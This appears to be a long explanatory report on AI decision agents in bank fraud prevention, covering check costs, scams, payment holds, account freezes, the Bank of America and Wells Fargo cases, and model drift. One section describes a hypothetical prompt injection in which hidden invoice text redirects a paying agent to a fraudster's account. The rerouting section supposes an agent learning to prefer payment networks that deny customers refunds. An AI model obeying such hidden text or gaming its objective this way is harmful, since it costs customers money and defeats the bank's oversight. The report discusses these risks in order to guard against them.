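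The cheapest choice depends on the transaction amount. For a €60 purchase, where a missed fraud costs €60, the check is cheaper than approving only above a fraud probability of about 2.4%. The law may still require a check below that point, for example if the customer is abroad and the bank considers the location abnormal. For a €4,800 transfer, the check is cheaper than declining only up to about 1.9%, if a false decline still costs €20. Above that, declining is cheaper because a fraudster can pass the check one time in five.

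After the check, the agent has to update its estimate of the probability that a stranger is using the account. If the estimate was 10%, a successful check reduces it to about 2.3%. Asking for the same fingerprint again would reduce it by much less, since whatever got a fraudster past the first check will probably work again. A second check should use a different factor or channel, such as a card reader after a phone.

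### Scams, where the real customer passes

All of this assumes that the fraudster faces the check. In an authorised payment scam, the real customer faces it and passes every time, so the expected cost of checking is 0.20 + 500p + (1 − p), which is always more than the 500p for approving. At any level of suspicion, the bank would pay for a check that stops no scams and turns away some honest customers.

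Passing the check doesn't make a scam less likely either. If the bank puts the probability of a scam at 10% before the check, that probability rises to about 10.5% after a pass, because a few honest customers drop out and no scam victims do. An agent that treats a pass as a sign of safety would misjudge these payments.

Scams now make up most of the fraud on bank transfers, around 70% according to Illing. Dirk Findeisen of msg Rethink Compliance said in the same webinar that customers bear about 85% of credit-transfer fraud losses. If 70% of the fraud in the example were scams, 76% of the fraudulent payments would pass the check, and the range in which the check is cheapest would shrink from 0.3%–15.8% to about 1.0%–4.7%. If scams made up more than about 92% of the fraud, the check would never be the cheapest option. The agent therefore can't determine from a single fraud score whether an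 identity check will help. It needs separate estimates for whether a stranger is using the account and whether the customer is being deceived.

Other interventions are meant to reach the deceived customer. A warning can describe the scam the bank suspects, for instance by telling Anna that her bank will never ask her to move money to a safe account. Asking about the purpose of the payment gives the bank new evidence, which an agent can compare with information about the payee. If Anna says she is paying a roofer and the account belongs to a nine-day-old business selling phone cases, the agent has a reason to stop the payment. A delay gives her time to talk to someone other than the fraudster, and UK law now allows banks to delay some suspected scam payments by up to 72 hours. A member of staff can ask follow-up questions by phone. According to Banker & Tradesman, some American banks are also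 testing a system in which a trusted contact helps verify suspicious transactions.

Fraudsters can prepare their victims for each of these. The man on the phone can tell Anna that the warning is routine, that she should say she is paying a roofer, and that corrupt staff at her branch may ring to stop her. A call from the bank also looks much like a call from a fraudster, so the customers who know the most about scams may be the least willing to answer it.

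An intervention can be worth using even if most scams get past it. If it costs m per payment and stops a share d of scams, it pays for itself when 500 × p × d is greater than m. Suppose p, the probability of a scam, is 1%. A warning that costs 0.05 in lost time needs to stop only 1% of scams, while a question that costs 0.50 needs to stop 10%. A call that costs 10 can't pay for itself at that probability even if it stops every scam. If the probability is 10%, the call needs to stop one scam in five. This favours warnings and questions when suspicion is mild, and delays and calls when it is strong. However, the formula doesn't account for how often customers see warnings, and those who see one on every payment will probably stop reading them.

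To find out how many victims a particular warning stops from paying, a bank has to run a randomised trial, showing the warning to half the customers whose payments reach a certain level of suspicion and then counting the scams in both halves. Counting abandoned payments isn't enough, because some of them are legitimate. If 1% of the payments are scams and the warning stops a fifth of those, the bank needs about 35,000 payments in each half for a good chance of detecting the effect. It also has to wait months for victims of investment scams to realise they have been scammed, and it will miss victims who ignore the warning and pay from an account at another bank.

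National loss figures are a poor substitute for a trial. UK firms strengthened several defences around the time the refund rules began, so nobody can tell how much any one warning or question contributed to the fall in scams.

### Customers who can't complete the check

The example also assumes that 5% of honest customers fail the check or give up, and banks could easily get this number wrong. The UK and EU standards require a bank that uses the exemptions to record its fraud by value, its average payment and how often it used each exemption, but not how many honest customers failed a check or gave up. In 2020, the consultancy CMSPI forecast potential disruption from strong authentication of €108 billion for 2021, excluding the UK, but a forecast doesn't show how many people abandoned a payment. The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* cites an earlier review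 which found that the standards had reduced fraud but created burdensome friction for customers.

An average failure rate can also hide a small group that almost always fails. Suppose 3% of honest customers can't complete the check at all, and about 2% of the others fail or give up. The average is still about 5%. But for the 3%, asking them for a check amounts to refusing them, so the bank in the example turns them away once the probability of fraud reaches 0.3%. If the bank could only approve or decline, it would not refuse them until the probability reached 3.8%, about thirteen times as high.

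People without a smartphone are one example. When UK banks were introducing the checks in 2019, many relied on a text message or an app notification. Nearly one in five members surveyed by the consumer group Which? worried that they might be unable to pay if their bank offered no alternative. The survey is seven years old and measured concern rather than failed payments. The law doesn't require a smartphone, since a card reader and a PIN also provide two factors.

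Some circumstances make an identity check both more likely and harder to pass. A travelling customer may be in a location the bank considers abnormal, which rules out the low-risk exemption, while her phone has no signal to receive the code. A family that shares a tablet can produce unusual device data, and a fingerprint stored on the tablet may belong to someone other than the account holder. A blind customer may be unable to read a code from a card reader, and a customer with a tremor may use up the five attempts despite knowing the PIN.

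A decision agent could help here if the bank lets it choose between kinds of check. It could request the card reader if the customer's file shows that she has no smartphone, or offer a call if she has failed three app checks this month. If the bank knows that a customer fails half of her checks, then with the same costs it should check her only when the probability of fraud is between about 2.5% and 8.9%, provided the law lets it skip the check below that range. But a fraudster could also claim to have no phone, so the bank needs to record customers' needs in advance and not accept new ones during a suspicious payment.

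### When the customer sends software

Customers' agents undermine a different part of the bank's evidence. Fraud systems have long treated machine-like behaviour as a warning sign, because criminals use bots to test stolen passwords and cards. Sheryl Shinn, the chief information officer of Hometown Financial Group, told Banker & Tradesman that her systems check typing rhythm and mouse movements and block transactions that appear to come from a bot. A shopping agent that Anna chose herself would look much the same as a criminal's bot.

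The bank will decline Anna's genuine purchases if it keeps the old rule, but simply dropping the rule will let in criminal bots as well. Kate Walton of J.P. Morgan Payments argues that banks must learn to recognise abnormal behaviour by agents and must verify the agents themselves. According to The Paypers, the FCA similarly wants firms to plan how they will recognise a customer's agent, check its permissions and the customer's consent, and help customers when a payment goes wrong.

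Verifying the agent shows which software is making the request. The bank also needs to verify the agent's mandate, meaning the authority the customer has given it. If Anna has told her agent to buy running shoes for up to €120 before Friday, a genuine agent that tries to buy a €900 watch is acting outside its mandate. A decision agent could compare the payee, amount and date with a record of the mandate that Anna has signed. It should not rely only on her agent's account of what she authorised, because a fraudster could have deceived that agent.

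European law makes it hard to give such a mandate in advance, because the person paying must see the amount and the payee when they authenticate. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* describes three ways around this. The agent could use a token that stands for the customer's earlier authentication, the customer could authenticate once when setting up the agent, or the agent could pay only trusted beneficiaries. Payments to trusted beneficiaries fit the existing exemptions well, as do repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee. An agent looking for the cheapest running shoes doesn't fit them, because neither the shop nor the price is known when Anna sets it up.

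The bank can still ask Anna to approve each purchase, but then she loses much of the benefit of having an agent, and may soon approve everything without reading it. If the bank texts her a one-time code and her agent can read her messages, the agent can enter the code without her seeing it. A fingerprint on her own phone is better evidence that Anna is present.

The card industry is building systems for these checks. On 1 September, EMVCo (2026), which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, published a draft framework for establishing what a customer intended and whether they delegated authority to an agent. Westpac (2026) says that Mastercard's Agent Pay recognises and authenticates agents, and has launched in the United States and run in pilots elsewhere. Visa has signed up banks including ANZ, ING and NAB for its Agentic Ready programme in Australia. Google's Agent Payments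 Protocol provides a framework for merchants and payment processors, according to American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*. These descriptions come from companies with a commercial interest, and they don't show how much fraud the systems prevent. The systems also won't help a bank recognise an agent that logs in with Anna's password and clicks through her banking website as she would.

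On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published principles for agents that shop and pay, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). The principles aim to give customers and merchants choice and control over how they pay and get paid, and to keep transactions secure. The six banks warn that criminals could take over or impersonate agents and that some providers may favour payment methods with weaker safeguards. They also say that liability is unclear and that the process for resolving disputes leaves out some of the companies involved. The banks have an interest in these issues, because they could end up paying for the fraud and they compete with some of the payment methods they criticise. But customers seem cautious too. In PYMNTS's research, 50% of Americans said they had made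 a purchase with AI's help, and only 24% were willing to let an agent both shop and pay.

### Who pays when a fraudster deceives the agent

A verified agent with a valid mandate can still pay a fraudster. In RUSI's hypothetical invoice case, the small business lets its agent settle routine invoices below £1,000, and the fraudster's invoice contains a hidden instruction to use new bank details. The agent is genuine and the amount is within its limit, so the identity and mandate checks both succeed. Fraudsters are already reaching people who use AI to shop, before any payment is made. After the British shoe brand Russell & Bromley closed its website in 2026, ChatGPT included copycat sites in its answers to shopping questions.

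The business could argue that the payment was unauthorised, in which case the bank would normally refund it in full. UK law allows customers to consent to payments in advance, but agreeing to pay an invoice is arguably not the same as agreeing to follow a fraudster's instructions hidden inside it. The bank could reply that the agent settled an invoice, as the business had authorised it to do. The business could then claim under the scam refund rules, which cover very small businesses as well as consumers but may not apply when the fraudster deceived software instead of a person.

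The outcome affects how the bank's decision agent should treat the payment. Suppose the invoice is £900, a wrongful decline costs £20, and no excess applies. If the bank would have to refund the full amount, it should stop the payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 2.2%. If it would split a scam refund equally with the receiving bank, the threshold is about 4.3%. If it would owe nothing, it has no financial reason of its own to stop the payment. Until a court or regulator settles the question, the bank has to guess which threshold applies, unless it counts the customer's whole loss regardless of who bears it.

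There are reasonable arguments for placing the loss on each party. The customer chose the agent and decided how much freedom to give it, but probably can't judge how easily hidden text could fool it. The bank can compare a new account number with the supplier's old one, but it can't see the email the agent read. The agent's developer is best placed to make the software resist hidden instructions, yet the payment rules were written for customers, banks and merchants. American Express has voluntarily taken on some of this risk; an executive told American Banker that the company will cover errors involving AI agents. The UK government is asking whether its rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change.

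In the meantime, limiting the agent's mandate can prevent some of these losses. If the business authorises its agent to pay only existing suppliers, using bank details the business has already verified, the fraudster's new account number falls outside the mandate and the bank can stop the payment without detecting the hidden text. If the agent may choose its own payees, the bank has no such list and must rely on the same evidence about the payee's account that it would use if a person had been deceived.

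## Holding, freezing and rerouting payments, and the harm when it is wrong

If an identity check leaves a bank unsure about a payment, the bank can hold it, send it by another route or freeze the account. Any of these can harm a customer who has done nothing wrong, and a freeze can leave her unable to buy food. Banks get these powers mostly from legislation and account contracts. The best-documented harm comes from two American cases, in which the banks used automated filters much simpler than a decision agent.

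### How long a bank may hold a payment

UK law lets banks delay payments they suspect are fraudulent. Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, the money from an electronic transfer must normally reach the payee's bank by the end of the business day after the payer's bank receives the order. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, in force since 30 October 2024, let the payer's bank take until the end of the fourth business day if it suspects fraud. People often call this a 72-hour delay because it adds three business days.

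Suppose Anna sends £4,800 from one British account to another on a Thursday, and her bank's business days run from Monday to Friday. The bank has until the end of Friday to establish reasonable grounds to suspect that someone else's fraud or dishonesty led to the payment. If it does, it may hold the money until the end of the following Wednesday, six days after she sent it.

The power covers only sterling transfers within the UK that the customer authorised and started herself. It excludes card payments, direct debits and payments abroad. The bank may use the delay only to contact Anna, or someone else who can help it decide, and only for as long as that takes. If an agent left a payment waiting past the normal deadline without contacting anyone, the bank would be in breach.

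A high fraud score may not be reasonable grounds for delaying a payment. According to Grant Thornton's *Final guidance on delayed payments to prevent APP fraud*, the FCA expects banks to consider unusual payment patterns, the customer's vulnerability and suspicious recipient accounts. In Anna's case, the bank could defend a delay much more easily by citing a nine-day-old account that had received four large transfers from strangers since noon than by citing a score of 0.71. The FCA's consultation on the guidance, *GC24/5* (2024), says that the law does not oblige banks to delay payments.

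The bank doesn't need the special power for short enquiries, because the normal deadline already gives it until the end of the next business day. An agent's lookups take seconds or minutes, so the extra days matter when the bank has to contact a person.

By the end of Friday, the bank must also tell Anna that it has delayed the payment, why, and what it needs from her, unless telling her would be unlawful, as it can be when a bank has reported suspected money laundering. A message that mentions only "security checks" explains little, but the agent can't tell her everything it found, because the payee's other transactions are private. It could tell her that the payment resembles a "safe account" scam and ask who gave her the account number.

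A bank can easily lift a hold. Evans and Patel (2024), in *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud*, describe the delay as time for the customer to reconsider and withdraw the order. If Anna still wants to go ahead and the bank is still suspicious, it can refuse the payment. It must then normally tell her why, according to a Treasury policy note reproduced by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

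The bank must cover any charges and interest that the delay causes Anna, even if it never sends the payment, so she would get back a £40 late fee. The new liability does not cover her other losses. If the roofer gives her slot to someone else or a house purchase falls through, sending the money on Wednesday won't undo that.

The delay power belongs to the payer's bank. The payee's bank must normally credit the money once it arrives, and the FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) covers suspicious incoming payments separately. Agents at the two banks therefore need different rules, even when assessing the same nine-day-old account.

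A bank also needs enough people to resolve the holds it places. The fraud system in the earlier base-rate example stopped 5,795 payments out of a million. If the bank handles a million payments a day and each stop takes one person 15 minutes to resolve, it needs about 207 people working seven hours a day. With 50 people, it would fall behind by about 4,400 payments every day. At the four-day limit, it would have to release or refuse thousands of payments that nobody had checked. The threshold for a hold should therefore depend partly on how many holds the bank can resolve in time.

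### Holds in the EU and the United States

In the EU, the ten-second limit on instant transfers leaves no time to phone anyone. A bank that suspects an instant payment can refuse it and explain why, but it can't hold the order while it investigates. For an ordinary euro transfer, the bank has until the end of the next business day.

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation may relax this. Binar's *PSD3 PSR end of PSD2 era*, an unofficial guide, says banks will be able to delay or hold suspect instant transfers and will have to block suspicious payments in defined circumstances. A bank should check the guide against the final legal text before designing an agent around it. The guide also describes a waiting period before a higher spending limit takes effect, modelled on the four hours that Dutch banks use. The wait applies to every customer who raises a limit, so it doesn't depend on the bank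 suspecting fraud.

The new regulation may leave an agent no choice when the payee's name doesn't match the account number. At present, Anna gets a warning and can still make the payment. Under the agreed text, the bank will have to refuse the order and inform her, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). This would stop some scams, but it could also stop a payment to a roofer who trades under one name and banks under another. The Paypers expects the name check to cover all credit transfers starting between May and July 2029.

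The regulation will also give banks a reason to stop more payments. Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* says the regulation links refunds to a bank's failure to monitor transactions. A bank could then lose money if it misses a warning sign, but might pay nothing to a customer whose genuine payment it refuses.

In the United States, a federal rule called Regulation CC sets how soon customers can use money from cheques and other deposits, and it lets a bank wait longer when it has reason to doubt a cheque. For outgoing electronic payments, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act makes a bank liable for the damage if it fails to make a transfer on time, provided the account's terms required the transfer. A contract that allows delays for suspected fraud may therefore give the bank considerable freedom, subject to state law.

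Congress may change this. On 30 June 2026, the House Financial Services Committee advanced bills that would give banks more flexibility to fight payment fraud. PYMNTS's *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills* (2026) reports that members had clashed over whether federal standards should replace state ones. The committee vote doesn't itself give banks new powers, despite the article's headline.

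### What a hold achieves

UK sending firms achieved a 16% recovery rate on reimbursable scam claims. At that rate, a bank that sends a £4,800 scam payment can expect to get back about £770. If the bank instead holds the payment and the customer cancels it, the full £4,800 is safe, so the hold saves about £4,030.

Holds also catch genuine payments, and some victims insist on paying anyway. Suppose one in seven held payments is a scam, as in the earlier example, and the bank releases a payment if the customer insists. The table shows the average harm each of the six wrongful holds could do before holding payments stopped being worthwhile.

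| Share of scam victims who cancel during the hold | £4,800 payments | £900 payments |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | £336 | £63 |
| 10% | £67 | £13 |

The shares are invented, but they illustrate how much the value of a hold depends on what the bank does during it. If the bank asks good questions and half the victims cancel, even a fairly disruptive hold on a £4,800 transfer is justified. If it sends a vague message and one victim in ten cancels, holding £900 payments probably does more harm than good. A hold also saves nothing if the victim cancels and then pays the fraudster from an account at another bank.

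A bank can learn its own figures by recording how each hold ends and whether the customer later reports a scam. Industry-wide figures would also help. Hogan Lovells' *FCA consults on Approach Document changes to support proposed payments delay legislation* (2024) describes the FCA's plan to begin by collecting data, such as the number, value and length of delays, from firms on a voluntary, ad hoc basis. Those figures would show how often banks use the power to delay payments, but the calculation above also needs the share of held payments that were scams and the share of victims who changed their minds.

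### Sending a payment another way

A bank can reroute a payment without the customer noticing. It might use a different processor because the usual one has failed, a different network because it is cheaper, or a slower queue to allow time for review. The effects on customers depend largely on the networks' rules, whether an agent or ordinary routing software makes the choice.

Rerouting doesn't usually need a special legal power. The bank relies on its contract with the customer, and it still has to carry out the order she gave within the normal time limit. But a change of network can alter what she pays and what happens if something goes wrong:

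| Change of network | Effect on speed | Effect on cost or rights |
|---|---|---|
| UK: Faster Payments to CHAPS | Same day, if the bank sends it before the cut-off | Similar scam refund rules, but many banks charge the customer a fee |
| EU: instant transfer to ordinary transfer | Up to the end of the next business day | No saving for the customer, because banks can't charge more for instant transfers |
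| US: FedNow or RTP to ACH | From seconds to a day or two | The sender can reverse some errors, such as duplicates, for a few days |
| US: ACH to a wire transfer | Often faster | Federal consumer protections for electronic transfers generally don't cover wires |

The most worrying effect of rerouting is on refunds. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA consults on guidance changes to support new legislation addressing APP fraud* (2024) explains that the UK's refund requirement for scams applies within Faster Payments. On a £4,800 scam, the sending bank owes £2,400. If an agent sent the same payment through a network with no refund rule, the bank would owe nothing, so an agent told to minimise fraud losses could learn to prefer that network. A fixed rule can prevent this by barring any reroute that reduces the customer's refund rights without her consent.

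A bank can also hold a payment without notifying the customer by moving it to a slower queue. In the UK, the duty to explain a delay comes with the special power to delay payments, which a bank doesn't need if the money arrives by the end of the next business day. Anna could therefore believe on Thursday evening that she had paid the roofer, when the money would not leave until Friday afternoon. In the EU, a customer who orders an instant transfer has asked for something an ordinary transfer doesn't provide, so it would be safer for the bank to refuse the instant order and ask whether she would accept the slower one.

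A successful change of processor should make no difference to the customer. The main danger is paying twice. If the first processor is slow but still running, and the agent tries again through a second, the roofer may receive £9,600. The bank has to confirm that the first attempt failed before making another, because it can't simply take back an instant payment and would depend on the roofer to return the money. The bank doesn't need to tell Anna about a successful change of processor, but it should tell her before the money leaves if a reroute changes the arrival time, the price or her rights.

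### Freezing an account

A bank might freeze an account because it suspects that a stranger controls it, that it has received stolen money, or that the account holder is committing fraud. Courts order some freezes, and in those cases an agent has nothing to decide.

In the UK and the EU, payment services law lets a bank block a card or online access if the contract gives it that right and it has an objective reason, such as suspected fraud. The bank must tell the customer beforehand if possible, and otherwise immediately afterwards, unless doing so would be unlawful or compromise security. It must lift the block once the reason no longer applies, but the law sets no fixed deadline for this.

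Under money-laundering law, a UK bank that wants official consent to handle suspicious money generally has to wait up to seven working days for an answer. If the authorities refuse, it must wait another 31 days, and a court can extend this by months. During that time, the bank may not be allowed to tell the customer why she can't use her money.

A customer may first notice a freeze when her card is declined in a supermarket. Her rent and direct debits then fail, and depending on the type of freeze, her wages may not arrive either. After the bank lifts the freeze, she still has to make the missed payments and repair her relationship with her landlord.

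Closing an account can require more warning than freezing one. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) describes UK rules that require a payment firm to give 90 days' notice, up from two months, before ending an open-ended contract made on or after 28 April 2026. The firm must also give reasons specific enough for the customer to understand. A freeze can take effect in a second, and if the bank leaves it in place for weeks without investigating, the customer has in effect lost the account without that notice.

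### Bank of America's fraud filter

In 2020, Bank of America was delivering unemployment benefits on prepaid cards for 12 US states. Fraud rose sharply during the pandemic. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* says that identity thieves targeted genuine cardholders, while other criminals obtained benefits and then reported false thefts to get more money. The bank had to distinguish real reports of theft from false ones.

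At first, Bank of America's investigators could compare the location of a withdrawal with the customer's home, watch footage from a cash machine or contact the customer. On 28 September 2020, the bank introduced an automated filter with three indicators, which the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against the bank doesn't name. If a theft report met any of them, the bank rejected the report and generally froze the account. A customer who rang to report that a thief had emptied her card could therefore lose access to her next benefit payment.

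By 8 June 2021, the bank had used the filter to reject about 188,000 reports from customers who the CFPB says were wrongly refused. Customers with frozen accounts went weeks, sometimes months, without their benefits, and the bank also turned away new benefit payments. Some customers missed phone and utility bills, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession.

In California, customers had great difficulty reversing a freeze. The bank's rejection letters didn't mention the freeze, and some people never received a separate notice. The bank generally required customers to prove their identity to the state's employment department, but it hadn't told the department about the filter. In July 2020, the department had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week. In August, it answered and resolved 1% of its calls.

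The bank also applied the filter to old cases, reversing refunds on more than 11,000 reports that it had already investigated and paid. A separate fault stopped the freezes from working between 4 October and 2 December 2020. On or about 17 December, after discovering the fault, the bank froze most of the accounts it had missed.

Staff had expected mistakes. In an internal presentation from September 2020, they acknowledged that establishing fraud would take a detailed review of individual accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". But the bank had other ways to cope with the backlog. American law gives a bank ten business days to investigate a reported theft, or 45 calendar days if it provisionally credits the customer in the meantime, and some cases can take 90. The bank could also have let customers prove their identity directly to its own staff. It started doing so on 18 March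 2021, when it replaced the freezes with blocks that it lifted once a customer had passed the check.

The order banned Bank of America from rejecting theft reports on these cards, or freezing the accounts, solely because of an automated fraud filter. It required the bank to repay wrongly rejected claims, pay a lump sum for the effects of the lockout and let customers seek more through an independent administrator. JD Supra's *CFPB Fines Large National Bank* reports a $100 million penalty payable to the CFPB and a separate $125 million fine from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

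### Wells Fargo's frozen accounts

From at least 2011 until October 2016, an automated system at Wells Fargo flagged accounts that might have received a fraudulent deposit. The bank typically responded by freezing the whole account and the customer's other accounts.

If Anna had £600 of her own and paid in a suspect cheque for £2,000, holding the cheque would have left her the £600. Wells Fargo froze the whole account, so she would have lost access to that money too. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against Wells Fargo says that customers couldn't use their money for at least two weeks on average, until the bank closed their accounts and returned it. The freezes affected more than a million customers.

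In its announcement, the CFPB blamed the freezes on a faulty automated filter. According to its order, however, the system flagged accounts "for employee review" and the bank relied largely on the results. The system may have been wrong often, but it was the bank's policy to lock every account in response to a doubtful deposit. A more accurate filter would have reduced the number of innocent people affected, but the freeze would have been just as severe for the rest.

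Wells Fargo later began holding individual deposits where that was enough to prevent further fraud. The order required this whenever it was reasonable, but let the bank block all withdrawals when necessary. Compensation for the freezes came to over $160 million, or very roughly $160 per customer, with a minimum of $150 where it applied. For a customer who went two weeks without any money, $150 is about $11 a day. The $1.7 billion penalty covered failures in car loans and mortgages as well as the freezes. PYMNTS's *CFPB Terminates 2022 Consent Order Against Wells Fargo* reports that the agency has since ended the order.

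### Who a wrongful freeze hurts most

The harm a freeze does depends on whether the customer has other money or credit. A customer with a credit card and savings at another bank can still buy food and pay rent, but someone who keeps £300 in her only account, where her wages are also paid, may be in arrears within days. Bank of America's cardholders were especially vulnerable because they had lost their jobs and the frozen cards held their unemployment benefits.

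Recent migrants may face a higher risk of an account freeze and find it harder to cope with one. They may have a short account history, send money abroad or receive it from several relatives, all of which a fraud model can flag as unusual. They may also have no other bank account to use during a freeze. A bank can test for this by comparing how often it wrongly freezes the accounts of recent migrants and of other customers, and how long each group waits for release.

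Harm to a small firm can spread to people who aren't the bank's customers, such as employees waiting for wages. A sole trader is even worse off if the bank freezes linked accounts, as Wells Fargo did, because the freeze can halt the business and stop the family's spending.

Complaint figures can miss much of this harm. The UK ombudsman receives relatively few complaints about payment delays, which is reassuring about short holds but is weak evidence about freezes. In the Bank of America case, customers spent hours a day on the phone, dealing with dropped calls and wrong information. Before March 2021, the bank made exceptions only for Californians whose hardship complaints reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. Someone without such help could suffer just as much and never appear in the figures managers saw. A bank would learn more by tracking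 how long every customer with a frozen account waits, whether or not they complain.

### What carries over to decision agents

Both filters were much cruder than a decision agent. Bank of America's three indicators did not include the customer's explanation, while an agent could compare locations, read the account history and ask her what happened. The bank's argument that individual review was unmanageable would be weaker today because software could do much of the work that its investigators stopped doing.

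But an agent wouldn't have fixed the other failures. Even with a better investigator, Wells Fargo's response would still have cut innocent customers off from all their accounts. If Bank of America's agent had wrongly frozen a Californian's account, she would still have had to call an office that resolved one call in a hundred. A bank should make sure it can unfreeze accounts quickly before it lets an agent freeze them, and it should require the agent to use the mildest action that contains the suspected fraud.

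A new version of an agent might reach a different conclusion about a theft report that the bank settled last year. Testing the new version on old reports is sensible, but the bank should take back a refund only if it has new evidence about the customer, not just because the new version reached a different conclusion.

Mistakes may also be harder to trace when an agent makes them. Bank of America could search for every report that had met one of its three indicators. An agent might freeze one customer's account because of her location and another's because of how she described the theft, and write a plausible explanation for each. The bank would then need to reconstruct many separate decisions to find everyone it owed compensation.

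The order bans freezes based "solely" on an automated filter, but it doesn't specify whether an agent could impose one after gathering evidence and questioning the customer. Such an agent does more than the filter did, but it is still automated. The order bound one bank and one type of card, so it doesn't settle the question for anyone else. The unfairness test behind both orders applies more widely. Under that test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. A freeze that a customer can lift within an hour by visiting a branch would do much better on the test than one that takes weeks of phone calls to lift, whatever kind of software imposed it.

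In the EU, a bank that rejected theft reports as Bank of America did would face a stricter rule. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) concerned a Polish customer who typed her login details into a fake banking site and lost about €700. The court ruled that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent. The bank can then try to recover the money from the customer, but it has to prove gross negligence.

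The one exception applies when the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the national authority. A bank that used a filter to reject 188,000 theft reports would need to have and report such grounds for each one. The new Payment Services Regulation will give banks more time to investigate. According to the law firm Freshfields, a bank with objectively justified suspicions of fraud by the payer will be able to defer a refund for up to 15 business days if it gives its reasons in writing. An agent could use those days to collect evidence, but a customer with £300 in her only account might have to wait three weeks for money that may be hers.

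## How the system's decisions change over time

A bank tests a fraud system before switching it on, then runs it for months on payments that weren't in the test. During those months, the data, fraud patterns or the system itself can change in ways that make its decisions differ from those the bank tested. This change is called drift. It can cause the system to stop a different set of customers, even though nobody at the bank chose that. Most of the evidence on drift comes from simulations and public datasets of past transactions.

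### Four causes of drift

Customers change their habits. In December, for example, they buy more, shop later at night and buy from shops they have never used. The payments look different, but a payment with any given set of features is as likely to be fraudulent as before. Statisticians call this covariate drift. A good model can handle it, though it may stop more payments because more of them look unusual.

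Fraudsters who learn that banks distrust nine-day-old accounts can open accounts and leave them unused for three months. The bank then has much less reason to trust a three-month-old account than it once did. This is concept drift, a change in how the evidence relates to fraud. Aldridge and Krawciw assume that fraud rings adapt within days to weeks.

The bank changes the system when it retrains the fraud model, moves a threshold, gives the agent a new tool or rewrites a sentence of its instructions. Even a small change can alter the decision for someone whose score is near a threshold. In an experiment on credit data, Han found that a routine refresh of a model moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lending threshold.

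Suppliers also change the parts of the system they provide. The company behind the language model may release a new version, or a data provider may change how it rates payees' accounts. The agent can then treat Anna's transfer differently even though the bank has changed nothing.

A bank can narrow down the cause by keeping a fixed set of past payments, with all the evidence the agent saw, and running the system on them regularly:

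| Cause | Example | Do decisions on the stored payments change? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers change | More late-night shopping in December | No |
| Fraudsters adapt | Scammers switch to older accounts | No |
| The bank edits the system | A retrained fraud model | Usually |
| A supplier edits its part | A new version of the language model | Usually, if the test uses the supplier's live version |

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the bank has to run each stored payment through the agent several times to learn how much its decisions normally vary. If decisions on 1,000 stored payments usually differ in about 10 cases from one run to the next, but differ in 60 after a supplier's update, the update has probably changed the agent's behaviour.

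A broken data feed can look like drift. If the software that reports each phone's location starts returning blanks, the fraud model makes more mistakes. An engineer who sees only the error rate may retrain the model on the new data, which teaches it to ignore location. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) treats adapting to corrupted data as an error. The bank should fix the feed or go back to an earlier version.

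### Late and missing labels

To tell whether the system's decisions have become worse, the bank needs to know which payments were fraudulent. Customers report some card fraud within days, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes waiting periods of 120 days or more as common when payment firms evaluate fraud models. Victims of investment scams may take over a year to report them.

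These delays make recent results look too good. Suppose a bank misses 1,000 frauds every month, and customers report 400 of them within 30 days and the rest later. In early November, the bank's records show about 400 missed frauds for October and close to 1,000 for each month of the previous spring, so missed fraud seems to have fallen by more than half. The bank can correct for this by comparing what it knew about each month after the same number of days. But if fraudsters move to scams that customers take longer to report, early reports can fall even while total fraud rises.

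Payments that the bank blocks cause a different problem because they may never get a true label. Suppose customers send 1,000 payments a month to accounts at a new online bank, and 20 of these are fraudulent. The fraud model blocks the 300 that look most suspicious, including 15 of the frauds. The remaining 700 go through, and customers eventually report the other 5 frauds.

If engineers label every blocked payment as fraud, the training data will record 305 frauds in 1,000 payments, or 30.5%, when the true rate is 2%. The next model will block even more payments to the new bank, and engineers will label those as fraud too. Leaving the blocked payments out of the data causes the opposite error. The recorded fraud rate is then 5 in 700, or 0.7%, and the next model may let through frauds that the current one catches.

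A decision agent can make this worse if the bank uses the agent's case notes as labels. If the agent writes "confirmed scam" after holding a payment and nobody checks, that unverified judgment becomes training data for the next version.

Even excellent records of old payments can't prove that the system is safe today. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves this by comparing two possible cases. The bank's records are identical in both, but in one every payment the system now approves is genuine, and in the other every one is fraudulent. The bank can't tell from its records which case it is in, so to draw any conclusion about current risk, it has to assume some limit on how fast fraud can change.

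### Ways to get the missing labels

The cheapest remedy is to ask customers whether a blocked payment was genuine. This works reasonably well for stolen cards if the bank contacts the customer through a channel the thief doesn't control. It works badly for scams, because a deceived customer will say the payment is genuine.

Staff can also investigate a random sample of payments, which should include both those the system approved and those it blocked. If staff investigate only the payments the system flags, they will miss the frauds it doesn't flag.

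Deng simulated such checks on public datasets, one of which contains several months of online purchases. Scores decided whether a payment was approved, reviewed by a person or blocked, and the system could automate an action only when random checks had provided enough evidence that it was safe. With labels arriving three days late, staff had to look at the following shares of all payments:

| Share of payments chosen for a random check | Share staff had to review in total |
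|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

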